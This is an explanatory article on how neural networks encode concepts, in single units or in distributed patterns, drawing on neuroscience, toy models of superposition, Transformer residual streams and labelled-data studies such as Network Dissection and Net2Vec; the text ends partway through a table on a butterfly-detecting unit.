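# Single Units or Groups of Units: How Convolutional Networks and Transformers Encode Concepts

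## What it means for a concept to sit in one unit or in many

An artificial neural network converts its input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a series of long lists of numbers and computes its answer from the last list. A concept is a property of the input that people can name and judge, such as striped fur, a car wheel or a legal topic, and the lists carry information about such properties. Sometimes a single number rises whenever striped fur is in the picture and stays low otherwise, but in other cases only a pattern across many numbers shows that the fur is there. Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain encodes a concept in single neurons or in groups of them, and most of the vocabulary comes from them and from psychologists who built early network models.

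Whether a concept sits in one unit or in many determines how researchers can explain a network. If every concept had its own unit, they could list the concepts by examining the units one at a time. Bau (2024) points out in *Geometry of Distributed Representations* that if each unit takes part in many concepts, researchers know neither how the network stores a given concept nor which concepts to look for.

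### The parts of a network

A layer is one step of the computation that takes in a list of numbers and produces another. Each entry in the output list is a unit, or neuron, and its value for a particular input is its activation. A unit typically computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero.

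A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a grid with one value for each position, called a channel or feature map. Since the same filter produces every value in the grid, researchers usually treat the whole channel as one unit.

A Transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of an image, and carries a list of numbers for each token from layer to layer. This list is the residual stream, and every later component reads from it and adds its output back. Attention moves information between tokens by adding a weighted mixture of the other tokens' contents to each token's list. The feed-forward block then works on each token separately. It expands the list into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and shrinks the result back to the original size. The entries of that longer, hidden list are the Transformer's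 nearest equivalent to channels, and "unit" means one of them.

The activations of a layer with 500 units are also a point in a 500-dimensional space, with one axis for each unit. Much of what follows relies on this geometric picture.

### Local and distributed codes

The definitions still in use come from *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986). In a local representation, one unit stands for each entity. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units stands for each entity, and each unit helps represent many entities. Ten units that respond only to faces are therefore not a distributed code, because none of them helps represent anything else. *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (Plaut and McClelland, 2010) describes the contrast as one-to-one versus many-to-many.

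They were replying to the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, who had argued in 2009 that the very selective neurons found in some brain recordings are evidence for local codes. They argued in part that a code is local only relative to a chosen set of entities. Their example is an early model of reading with one layer of units for letters in particular positions and, above it, one layer of units for words. The letter layer is local with respect to letters but distributed with respect to words, because "time" switches on four letter units, each of which is also used in other words.

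Bowers denied this about the letter layer. Plaut and McClelland suggest that he was talking about where the model's knowledge is stored, not about its activity. The knowledge that "time" is a word is stored only in the connections of one word unit, and without that unit the model no longer recognises the word. Plaut and McClelland accept this but reply that the standard definitions concern activity.

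Spratling and Johnson (2004), in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, give a related reason why the boundary between local and distributed codes is unclear. If a code is local when people can label what its units prefer, then anyone can turn a distributed code into a local one by inventing words for those preferences.

The designers of an image classifier assign one output unit to each class, so the last layer has a localist code imposed on it, in the terms of *Optimal localist and distributed coding of spatiotemporal spike patterns* (2018). People disagree about the earlier layers, where nobody assigns concepts to units.

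### Sixteen coloured shapes

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe illustrated the range of possible codes by showing how units that are either on or off could represent sixteen coloured shapes, made by combining four colours with four shapes. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, reused the example in an informal note, *Distributed Representations* (2023).

| Thorpe's name for the code | What one unit stands for | Units needed | Units on for one object |
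|---|---|---|---|
| Local | one coloured shape, such as "red triangle" | 16 | 1 |
| Semi-local | one colour or one shape | 8 | 2 |
| Semi-distributed | a few colours, or a few shapes | fewer than 8 | 4 for a green square |
| Highly distributed | nothing that has a name | 4 | anywhere from 0 to 4 |

Olah argues that the codes above do not form a scale from less to more distributed, though their order suggests one, because the semi-local and highly distributed codes save units in unrelated ways. The semi-local code uses composition. Colour and shape are independent properties, so each has its own units, and an object is a combination of the two. The highly distributed code again treats the sixteen objects as unrelated items, and fits them into four units because four on/off units have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 patterns. This is an extreme form of superposition, which means storing more concepts than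 there are units.

The two codes differ in what the next layer can detect with a weighted sum and a threshold. With the local code, it can pick out any set of objects, for example black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles. With the semi-local code, it cannot pick out that set. The weights for "black" and "circle" would have to add up to more than the threshold, and so would those for "white" and "triangle", so all four together would exceed twice the threshold. But the weights for "black" and "triangle" must add up to no more than the threshold, and so must those for "white" and "circle", so the same four weights could not exceed twice the threshold. Hinton and colleagues gave the corresponding argument for dots on a plane, coded by separate units for their horizontal and vertical positions. They called this one side of the binding problem. The other side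 appears when two objects are present at once, because a red circle beside a blue square switches on the same four units as a blue circle beside a red square.

The highly distributed code works less well because a weighted sum cannot in general select even a single colour, and an in-between object, such as a purple square with rounded corners, has no sensible pattern.

There is also a trade-off between composition and superposition. A layer with m on/off units has 2<sup>m</sup> patterns. If n properties can occur in any combination, the layer must distinguish 2<sup>n</sup> situations, so it cannot represent more properties than it has units. If only one item occurs at a time, the layer can represent up to 2<sup>m</sup> items. Real inputs presumably fall in between, with many possible properties but few present at once. Thorpe's semi-distributed code fits this case. In it, units A and B together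 mean green, and D and E together mean square. Colours share units with other colours, and shapes with other shapes, but any colour can still be combined with any shape. Each unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts, but the combination A + B means only green.

A code can be distributed without superposition, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) says explicitly, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) accordingly treats superposition as one subtype of distributed representation. The philosopher Tim van Gelder used the word "superposition" more broadly in his thesis, *Distributed Representation*. He treated superposition as the essence of all distribution, but he meant that one point in the space of representations stands for many contents at once, which does not require more concepts than units.

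Olah also uses the local code to draw a lesson about linear probes, a very common method. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's activations that researchers fit to labelled examples to predict a concept. A probe for "red" would succeed perfectly on the local code by adding up the four units for red objects, even though nothing in that code represents red as a separate property. A successful probe therefore shows that the layer contains the information, but not what kind of code represents it.

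### A local code in one basis is distributed in another

Suppose that 50 units each rise by the same small amount when striped fur appears, and that no other unit reacts. The concept is spread across 50 units, but adding their activations and dividing by the square root of 50 gives a single number that rises with the fur. This weighted sum corresponds to a direction in the layer's space, which can serve as the first axis in a new basis (a set of axes used to describe the activations) whose axes are all perpendicular. In the new basis, striped fur changes only the first coordinate. The change of basis loses no information and preserves the distance between any two activations.

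Olah calls this a "trivial" sense of distributed and sets it aside, but it is nearly the whole issue for someone deciding whether to inspect units. Units are one basis among infinitely many, and they may be a good one or a poor one. There is some reason to expect a good one, because the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, which distinguishes the unit axes from other axes in the network's arithmetic. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that the architecture fixes the axes while training determines the directions for concepts, so the two need not coincide. *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) similarly summarizes the older work on convolutional networks, saying that researchers did find channels that act as concept detectors, but that a concept may lie along any direction. This is why researchers are interested in probes and in sparse autoencoders,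 which are small auxiliary networks that learn a new set of directions from the activations.

A layer with 500 units has room for only 500 perpendicular axes, so if it stores 2,000 concepts, rotating the axes cannot give each concept its own. A polysemantic unit therefore has at least two possible explanations. The layer may store more concepts than it has units, or it may store no more concepts than units but in directions that don't line up with them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, cites work from 2024 in which polysemantic units arose even though there were no more features than neurons. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), lists rotation, redundancy due to noise in training, and shortage of capacity as competing explanations, and reports that nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model. A polysemantic unit alone is thus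 weak evidence for superposition.

### Several copies are not a group code

Many units can respond to a concept because each of them represents it on its own. Page (2017), who defends local codes in psychology in *Localist models are compatible with information measures*, allows for this in his definition, which requires that every familiar item have *at least* one unit that responds to it more strongly than to anything else. Extra copies are useful because a system with one unit per face would lose its code for a face whenever it lost a unit. Spratling and Johnson make the same point with two units that have identical incoming weights. Someone who counts active units would have to call this pair a distributed code, although it is more naturally described as a local code with a spare.

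In a group code, by contrast, no member is enough by itself. It is hard to tell from recordings which kind of code is in use, and Page argues that Abbott, Rolls and Tovee, who are well-regarded neuroscientists, got it wrong. In 1996 they recorded from 14 face-responsive neurons in the temporal cortex of macaques. They could distinguish about ten faces with two or three neurons and, at the same accuracy, about a hundred with 11 to 13. They estimated that N neurons can represent roughly 3 × 2<sup>0.4N</sup> faces at 50% accuracy, and concluded that this exponential growth shows the code is "truly distributed".

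Page replies that detection would also improve with more units under a local code. A cell dedicated to his great-aunt would respond fairly strongly to his grandmother, who looked like her, and hardly at all to the wrestler Giant Haystacks. The cell therefore helps to tell those two apart although it stands for neither. Each additional cell, dedicated to a different face, adds a somewhat independent clue. Page also simulated a face-recognition network built with a local code, and it showed the same improvement. Since both kinds of code predict better detection with more units, an improvement from one unit to ten cannot by itself establish a group code, though this doesn't show that monkeys have a local code for faces.

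### Four measurements

Much of the disagreement about single units and groups comes from treating four different measurements as one.

The detection count is the number of units an observer must read to tell whether a concept is present. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014), a study of recordings from the human medial temporal lobe, defines a code as local if activity above a threshold in one neuron indicates only that concept, and as distributed if the observer needs several neurons.

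A second quantity is the number of concepts one unit responds to. Experimenters tend to underestimate it because they can test only a limited number of stimuli. Plaut and McClelland discuss a neuron, one of 850 recorded, that responded strongly to one face out of 27 and weakly to another. It might have responded to many other faces that weren't tested. For the medial temporal lobe, they cite an estimate that a familiar item activates about two neurons in every thousand. That fraction is small, but with about a billion neurons it comes to two million per item, and the same research gave an estimate of 50 to 150 objects per neuron. They also distinguish between how few units respond to an item and how unrelated the items that activate one unit are, since a code can be very sparse and still have highly polysemantic units.

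The removal count is the number of units an experimenter must switch off before the concept stops affecting what the network does. It depends on the later layers as well as the activations.

Finally, an experimenter can rotate a layer's axes at random and compare how well the new axes and the original units line up with concepts. If the units do no better, looking at them has no advantage over looking at random axes.

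Three units are enough to show the difference. In an example layer with copies, stripes switch on units 1 and 2, and wheels switch on unit 3. In an example layer with pairs, stripes switch on units 1 and 2, wheels switch on units 2 and 3, and grass switches on units 1 and 3. Here each image contains at most one of the three concepts, and some images contain none. In both cases, a unit in the next layer detects stripes by adding units 1 and 2. It fires when the sum is above 0.5 in the layer with copies and above 1.5 in the layer with pairs.

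| Measurement | Layer with copies | Layer with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Units needed to detect stripes | 1 | 2 |
| Concepts to which unit 1 responds | 1 | 2 |
| Units to remove before the report of stripes stops | 2 | 1 |
| Do unit axes respond to fewer concepts than random axes? | yes, 1 against 2 | yes, 2 against 3 |

The layer with copies has a lower detection count than the layer with pairs, but a higher removal count. An experimenter who only switched units off would find that no single unit matters for stripes in the layer with copies, even though each of two units detects them perfectly. In the layer with pairs, the experimenter would find that removing unit 1 abolishes the report, and might well conclude that unit 1 is a stripe unit, although it responds just as strongly to grass. The removal count can also change while the activations stay the same. If the threshold in the layer with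 copies rises from 0.5 to 1.5, removing one unit is enough to abolish the report.

In the layer with pairs, every unit is polysemantic, but the units are still cleaner than random axes, which would almost always respond to all three concepts. Some weighted sums of units are cleaner than both. The sum "unit 1 plus unit 2 minus unit 3" equals 2 for stripes and 0 for wheels, for grass and for an empty image, so a concept that takes two units to detect lies cleanly along one direction. If someone rotated the layer with copies at random and adjusted the next layer's weights to match, the network would give the same output for every image, but the layer's units would respond to both stripes and wheels and be no cleaner than random axes.

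## Why a network might share units between concepts

In the layer with pairs, three units encoded three concepts, so sharing did not reduce the number of units needed. Sharing is useful only when a layer has fewer units than there are concepts worth representing, and it causes some confusion between those concepts. Theorists have calculated how much confusion it causes and when training produces shared units anyway. Psychologists have argued that the same confusion can instead lead a network to develop units that each respond to one thing.

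### Room for more directions than units

A layer reads a concept from the previous layer by taking the dot product of that layer's activations with the concept's direction, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If each direction has length 1 and only concept A is active, at strength 1, the reading for concept B equals the dot product of the two directions, or their overlap. The overlap is zero if the directions are perpendicular. Any other value is a false signal, usually called interference.

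A layer with d units can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but random directions are nearly perpendicular when d is large. Their overlaps average zero and have a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.044 for 512 units. Ten thousand random directions in such a layer form about 50 million pairs, and on average fewer than one of those pairs overlaps by more than 0.25. Choosing the directions carefully would reduce the typical overlap very little. A lower bound that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* takes from frame theory implies that 10,000 directions in 512 dimensions must have a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.043.

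The false signals add up. If k concepts are active together at full strength, the reading for an absent concept fluctuates with a standard deviation of about √(k/d). Suppose the layer of 512 units stores 10,000 concepts and the next layer detects any concept whose reading exceeds 0.5. With five concepts active, it almost never detects an absent one. With ten active, it makes about two false detections per input, and with twenty, nearly sixty. Capacity therefore depends far more on how many concepts are active together than on how many the layer stores.

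The survey describes a 2026 theorem by Garg and colleagues that makes this precise for the worst case. If one fixed set of weighted sums must recover every combination of k active concepts, the number of units has to grow almost with the square of k, but only with the logarithm of the total number of concepts. A decoder that searches for a small set of concepts to explain the activations can work with a number of units roughly proportional to k, as in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. But the next layer of a network cannot carry out such a search in one step, because it computes only weighted sums and a simple nonlinear function.

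### Three concepts in two units

In a simple example, two units represent three concepts. The units' activations can be positive or negative, and each concept is a vector of length 1 at 120° to the other two. Concept A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87), so the dot product of any two is −0.5. The next layer reads each concept by taking a dot product with its vector and then applying a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

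| Concepts present | Activations of the two units | Readings for A, B, C | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one concept is present, all the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it, so the readout is perfect. When two are present, their readings are half the correct strength, but a threshold of 0.25 still picks out the right pair. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and the layer's activations are the same as for an empty input, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

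This code works well when the concepts rarely occur together. If each of the three occurs independently in 5% of inputs, exactly two occur together in about 0.7% of inputs, and all three in one input out of 8,000. If each occurs in half of the inputs, the code works poorly because at least two occur together in half of them.

Unit 1 rises with A and falls with B and C, while unit 2 rises with B, falls with C and doesn't change with A. Rotating the axes can't remove this mixing, because an axis in a plane can be perpendicular to at most one of the three arrows and so must respond to at least two concepts. The mixing here therefore comes from having fewer units than concepts.

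### When training leads to sharing

Training may not find a code even if that code would work in theory. *Toy Models of Superposition* tested this by training very small networks on artificial data built from known concepts. Each input is a list of n concept strengths. Each strength is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise lies anywhere between 0 and 1. The network uses weighted sums to compress the list into m units, where m is smaller than n. It then rebuilds the list by applying the same weights in reverse, adding a constant (the bias) for each concept, and applying a ReLU. Training minimises the sum of the concepts' squared errors, each multiplied by a fixed number called the concept's importance.

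Without the final ReLU, the network always kept the m most important concepts and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, the result depended on how sparse the concepts were. In one series, the network had to represent five concepts of unequal importance with two units. When the concepts were always present, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four concepts, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

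A calculation with two concepts and one unit shows why sparsity and importance both matter. It extends the survey's calculation, which assumes equally important concepts. Let A have importance 1 and B importance I, and let each be present, at strength 1, with probability p. If the network reserves the unit for A and always reports B as absent, its expected error is I × p. If it shares the unit, so that A pushes the activation up to 1 and B pushes it down to −1, it makes a mistake only when both are present and cancel out. The expected error is then (1 + I) × p². Sharing is better when p is less than I/(1 + I), so the less important B is, the rarer the concepts must be. The threshold is one half if they are equally important, but about 9% if B has a tenth of A's importance.

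The trained networks behaved in much the same way. Depending on sparsity and importance, the second concept was not represented, shared the unit with the first, or replaced the first, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. In larger runs, the less important concepts began to share dimensions first, and the most important ones kept their own until the data became very sparse.

Which concepts share units also depends on which ones occur together. Concepts that never occurred together received opposite directions, where they could not interfere with each other. Concepts that always occurred together received perpendicular directions if there was room, and neighbouring ones if not. In a network with ten dimensions and 20 concepts in two bundles of ten, the directions within each bundle were nearly perpendicular, and the overlap was between bundles.

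Later work has qualified this picture. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives every concept the same importance and still distinguishes a partial phase, in which the network drops some concepts while others overlap, from a full phase, in which it represents them all. A network can therefore drop a concept that is as important as those it keeps. The survey also describes work by Prieto and colleagues (2026) in which overlap between correlated concepts improves the reconstruction, because the presence of one is evidence for the other. It reports supporting evidence from Liu and colleagues (2025) as well. If directions are spread evenly, their squared overlaps average 1/m, which suggests that a network's loss should fall in proportion to 1/m as it gets wider. Across openly available language models, they found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with the predicted value of 1. This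 result is suggestive, although other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent.

### Computing is harder than storing

Layers also have to compute new things from what they receive, which is mostly what feed-forward blocks do. *Toy Models of Superposition* trained a network with 40 hidden ReLU units to output the absolute values of 100 inputs. An exact solution needs two units per input, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 units could handle only 20 inputs exactly. When each input was active at least 30% of the time, each unit served a single input. At 10%, a few units mixed inputs slightly, and at 0.1%, all of them mixed inputs heavily.

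In between, many units had one input with a large weight and several with small weights. Someone who looked only at the strongest activations of such a unit would find a single concept, because the mixing would show only at lower activations. This is a reason to be cautious about any method that interprets a unit from its top-scoring images.

Theoretical limits on computation are much tighter than those on storage. The survey summarises a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit about networks that must be able to compute any of a large family of simple logical functions. With a fixed number of layers and fixed precision, a network of width m can compute at most about m²/log m of these functions at once, whereas it can store exponentially many rare concepts.

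The evidence that training finds shared computation at all is less clear than the absolute-value experiment suggests. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 units to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs, and the result beat a network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the others. But Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to an accidental mixing of inputs in the task, and it disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the clean task. With squared error, the network handled only half of the inputs. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, each input used five to seven of the 50 units and each unit handled ten to twelve inputs. The survey that describes all three studies draws no general rule from them, but they do show that the number and rarity of concepts are not enough to predict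 whether units will share a computation, because the training objective also matters.

### Holding several things at once

Psychologists and neuroscientists call the interference problem the superposition catastrophe. In the layer with pairs, each concept switches on two of the three units. If units can only be on or off, an image with any two of the three concepts switches on all three units, so the layer doesn't show which two are present. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014), in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, argue that this ambiguity is why some neurons in the cortex are so selective, since short-term memory has to keep several words, objects or faces active at once.

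Researchers trained a network to hold words in memory, according to the University of Bristol press release *Why do some neurons respond so selectively to words, objects and faces?* (2014). Each unit responded to many words when the network had to store one word at a time, but the network developed units that responded to a single word when it had to store several at once. If RACHEL, MONICA and JOEY each have their own unit, all three units can be active together without ambiguity.

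In a follow-up, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) show more exactly when this happens. They used a network with 200 hidden units and 1,000 possible three-letter words built from 30 letters. They varied the size of the training vocabulary (30 or 300 words) and whether the network was given single words or had to recall lists of up to nine words. They scored each unit by the smallest gap between its activation for a word containing a given letter and for a word without it.

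Selective units appeared in only one of the four conditions, the one with lists drawn from the large vocabulary. In that network, 33 units scored above 0.1 in size, together covering 23 of the 30 letters, and units for 14 letters met the stricter criterion of 0.5. The network also recalled new words well. The network trained on lists from 30 words recalled familiar words but failed badly on new ones. Training on lists seems to be the cause, because a network trained on the same 30 words one at a time got 81% of new words right. Bowers and colleagues favour an explanation that builds on an earlier proposal by the psychologists Botvinick and Plaut. They suggest that a network trained on few words can resolve an ambiguous blend by guessing the most likely familiar list, which doesn't help with new words, and that 300 words give too many candidates for guessing to work.

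Removing one letter unit made the network fail, on average, on about a quarter of the words with that letter and on almost none of the others. The effect varied widely between units. For the letter "i", removing a unit with a score of 0.42 made the network fail on every word containing the letter, while removing another with a score of 0.99 caused no failures on those words.

These results are consistent with the capacity argument, even though a larger vocabulary led to more selective units. The units were selective for letters, and with 200 units for 30 letters, the network had enough units to dedicate one to each letter. Both lines of work suggest that selectivity depends on how many things are active together. *Toy Models of Superposition* found dedicated units when concepts were frequent and therefore often coincided, and Bowers and colleagues found them when the task forced words to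 coincide.

The ambiguity argument shows only that concepts which occur together need separable patterns, and giving each concept its own unit is just one way to provide them. Thirty letters could lie along 30 perpendicular directions, each spread over all 200 units, and a sum of those patterns would be perfectly readable if the units simply added their inputs. But each unit in this network applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that flattens out at 0 and 1, which distorts a sum of spread-out patterns. The argument therefore needs to account for this nonlinearity to explain why units become selective.

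### Why some layers favour the unit axes

A function that acts on each unit separately, such as a ReLU, preserves the directions of the unit axes but distorts most others. For example, suppose two units carry concepts A and B along the perpendicular directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). If only B is present, the activations are (0.71, −0.71), and a ReLU turns them into (0.71, 0). The reading along B's direction drops from 1 to 0.5, and the reading along A's rises from 0 to 0.5, so the two readings no longer show the next layer which concept was present. If A and B had lain along the unit axes, the ReLU would have left both readings unchanged.

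Activations after a ReLU are never negative. If each concept adds a pattern of non-negative activations, two patterns can be perpendicular only if they share no active units. A layer with 512 units could then represent 512 concepts along perpendicular directions only by giving each concept exactly one unit. The opposite arrows and the 120° arrangement are also impossible after a ReLU, because both need negative values.

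*Toy Models of Superposition* added a ReLU to the hidden layer and found the expected kinds of codes. With ten concepts and five units, each unit carried one concept when concepts were present at least half the time. When they were present between 20% and 50% of the time, three units still carried one concept each and the other two shared three concepts. At 4% or less, each concept corresponded to a pair of units. So even the shared codes used small sets of units instead of spreading every concept over the whole layer. However, if the network can add a positive bias to the hidden units, it can shift them all into the range where a ReLU changes nothing, which removes the reason for concepts to align with units. The networks did this whenever the experiment allowed it, because copying inputs requires no nonlinearity. Layers that need the ReLU for their computation have less freedom to do so.

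The residual stream of a Transformer is different, because no function acts on its coordinates one at a time, apart from a small effect of the normalisation step. Rotating the stream's axes and adjusting the weights to match would not change the network's outputs. A concept should therefore spread over all d coordinates, with roughly 1/√d of its strength in each. The blog post *Residual Streams* notes that convolutional networks with residual connections are different, because they apply ReLUs along the residual path.

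Real Transformers do not follow this rule. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates took on extreme values, far more than an arbitrary choice of axes would produce. Changing the normalisation step made no difference. They then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. It performed just as well, and the extreme values disappeared from the stream but remained in the coordinates in which the layers compute. This left them suspecting Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately and so treats the existing axes as special. A later forum post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that a small language model trained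 with plain gradient descent had no special axes in its stream. These results do not show that single coordinates of the stream stand for concepts, since a coordinate can take extreme values without representing anything people could name.

### What trained networks could refute

For convolutional channels, all three arguments suggest a fairly selective code, with more mixing in later layers. Early channels detect common things such as edges, and later ones detect rarer things such as floppy ears. *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that the share of polysemantic units rises with depth in InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier. Interference depends on the number of concepts at the same position in the image, since each position has its own list of activations. Concepts at different positions in a crowded scene can therefore share channels with little interference until a later step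 averages over all positions. Narrow layers should have more interference, and *Spectral Superposition* (2026) mentions a study of small convolutional networks in which bottlenecks increased the interference between feature maps.

The same reason for units to align with concepts applies to feed-forward units in language models, but the pressure to share units between concepts is much stronger. Language models represent many extremely rare things, such as individual people mentioned in fewer than one token in a million. Units that respond to several concepts should therefore be common, but feed-forward units should still be more selective than random directions. For the residual stream, the capacity argument predicts many overlapping directions, and the ambiguity argument predicts nearly perpendicular directions for concepts that often occur together. Neither argument gives a reason to expect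 individual coordinates to be selective.

| Comparison in trained networks | Predicted result | What the opposite result would count against |
|---|---|---|
| Rare and common concepts of similar importance | rare concepts share units more | the capacity argument |
| Pairs of concepts that share a unit, and random pairs | sharing pairs occur together less often | both the capacity and the ambiguity arguments |
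| Training on one object at a time, and on several at once | more selective units with several | the ambiguity argument |
| Channels or feed-forward units, and random axes | units respond to fewer concepts | the argument from the nonlinearity |
| Coordinates of the residual stream, and random axes | no difference in how well they match concepts | the claim that the stream has no special axes for concepts |

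Finding a polysemantic unit or a single-concept unit doesn't refute any of these arguments, because the toy networks contained both, often in the same layer. *Spectral Superposition* recounts how polysemantic units can form by accident during training, even in layers with spare capacity. Random starting weights happen to align two concepts with the same unit early on, and training then reinforces the overlap.

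Widening a layer may not reveal whether networks share units between concepts because they have too few units. In the toy networks, doubling the number of units doubled the number of concepts represented, so the ratio of concepts to units stayed the same as long as some concepts remained unrepresented. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) takes a more controlled approach, spreading a fixed number of weights over more units with the aim of reducing interference and improving performance. But better performance would not show that the extra units each came to represent a single concept. Showing that requires comparing individual units with labelled concepts before and after the change.

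## Tests with labelled data: how many units it takes to detect a concept

Comparing units with concepts requires data in which people have labelled where each concept occurs. Researchers can then measure how well a single unit predicts the labels and how much better a weighted combination of units does. The results help estimate the detection count but provide little evidence about the removal count, because these tests read a layer without changing it.

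### Matching channels to labelled pixels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, but those for scenes and textures apply to whole images. The method scores each channel of a convolutional network against every concept:

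1. Run all the images through the network and find the activation that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge the channel's map to the size of the image and mark every pixel above that value.
3. Count the pixels that have both the channel's mark and the concept's label, and divide by the number that have at least one of the two. Both counts run over the whole dataset, and the ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU.
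4. If the channel's highest IoU is above 0.04, call it a detector for that concept. The score of a layer is the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

Suppose a channel marks 10,000 pixels, people have labelled 20,000 pixels as "wheel", and 3,000 pixels are in both sets. The IoU is 3,000/27,000, or 0.11, which is above the cut-off, so the channel counts as a wheel detector. Yet only 30% of the pixels it marks belong to wheels, and it marks only 15% of all wheel pixels. Much weaker matches also pass. If the channel and the concept each cover 10,000 pixels, an overlap of 770 is enough. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

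They also compared the labels with human judgement, using AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers. In the fifth, people agreed on an interpretation for 194 of the 256 channels. Raters accepted the automatic label for 71% of those channels and human-written labels for 91%. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden has few labels for simple visual patterns.

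### Units against random axes

With 1,197 concepts, almost any direction might match one of them. Earlier work had reported that random combinations of units were as interpretable as single units. Bau and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the 256 axes of the last convolutional layer in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The rotation reduced the number of concepts with a detector by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less.

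A rotation loses no information, so the result shows that the unit axes are special, as expected for channels from the argument about the nonlinearity. But the result comes from one layer of one network, and random axes are a weak baseline. Units could do much better than random axes and still do worse than directions chosen to fit the concepts.

Training conditions also affected the number of detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training, reduced the number considerably even though the network's accuracy rose slightly. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the axes to rotate during training. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on single objects, perhaps because a scene contains several objects. This difference is consistent with the ambiguity argument, but the datasets differ in many other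 ways.

Widening the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels produced detectors for many more concepts and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. Widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 channels, produced detectors for few additional concepts. This fits the idea that a shortage of units had forced some concepts to share them, but the wide network also lacked AlexNet's fully connected layers, so width was not the only change.

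### How much a combination adds

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, used the same images to compare the best single channel with a weighted combination of all channels in a layer. They mainly studied an AlexNet trained on objects. To locate a concept, they thresholded each channel at the top 0.5% of its activations, as in Network Dissection, and learned one weight per channel. To decide whether an image contained the concept, they averaged each channel over the image and fitted a linear probe to the averages. They chose channels and weights on training images and scored them on other images.

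The combination located concepts at least as well as the best channel did for 92% of concepts in the first layer and 76% in the fifth. It classified images at least as well for between 85% and 90% of concepts in every layer. Results for colours improved by up to four times. In a comparison of several networks, results improved by two to four times for those trained with labels and by five to six times for those trained without human labels. This suggests that networks trained without human labels spread these concepts over more channels.

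Most of the combinations that performed worse than a single channel had overfitted. In the fifth layer, combinations classified 133 concepts worse than a single channel did, and 103 of those concepts had at most 20 training images.

The number of channels needed depended on the concept and the task:

| Task | Concepts | Channels at which performance levelled off or peaked |
|---|---|---|
| Locating | materials and parts | 8 |
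| Locating | objects | 16 |
| Locating | colours | 128 |
| Classifying | scenes | about 15 |
| Classifying | most other categories | up to 50 |

These are small groups in a layer of 256 channels. Later work still uses the sparse version for comparison. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023), for example, includes a Net2Vec baseline with 16 channels.

Part of the gain for colours may come from the threshold. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour labels, so an average colour covers about 9% of all pixels. A single channel marks only 0.5% of positions, so its IoU for such a colour can't exceed about 0.055 even if every mark is correct. A combination of channels can mark a much larger area. The classification task has no such ceiling, but it is biased in another way, because its "single channel" is the one with the largest weight in the full combination,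 which isn't necessarily the channel that works best alone.

Fong and Vedaldi also found that concepts share channels. In the first layer, about 15% of the channels were each the best choice for at least 20 concepts in the locating task. This is limited evidence of sharing, because the procedure assigns a best channel to every concept, including those that no channel represents well, and the average was already 10.7 concepts per channel. A more informative example is a channel in the fifth layer that was active on the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. It may represent a single property that the list of labels lacks, in which case it is not polysemantic.

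For 82% of concepts in the fifth layer, the channels that scored well alone also tended to have larger weights in the combination. Some channels therefore carried much more of a given concept than others did, but adding more channels still helped.

### One unit, five verdicts

The same unit can look like an excellent or a poor detector, depending on the measure. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) recorded AlexNet's activations for 721,536 images that it had classified correctly. One unit in a fully connected layer responded to Monarch butterflies, which appeared in 1,241 of the images.

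| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Precision among the 60 strongest activations | 0.98 | 59 of the 60 images show a Monarch |
| Recall at the same threshold | 0.05 | those 59 are about 5% of all Monarch images |
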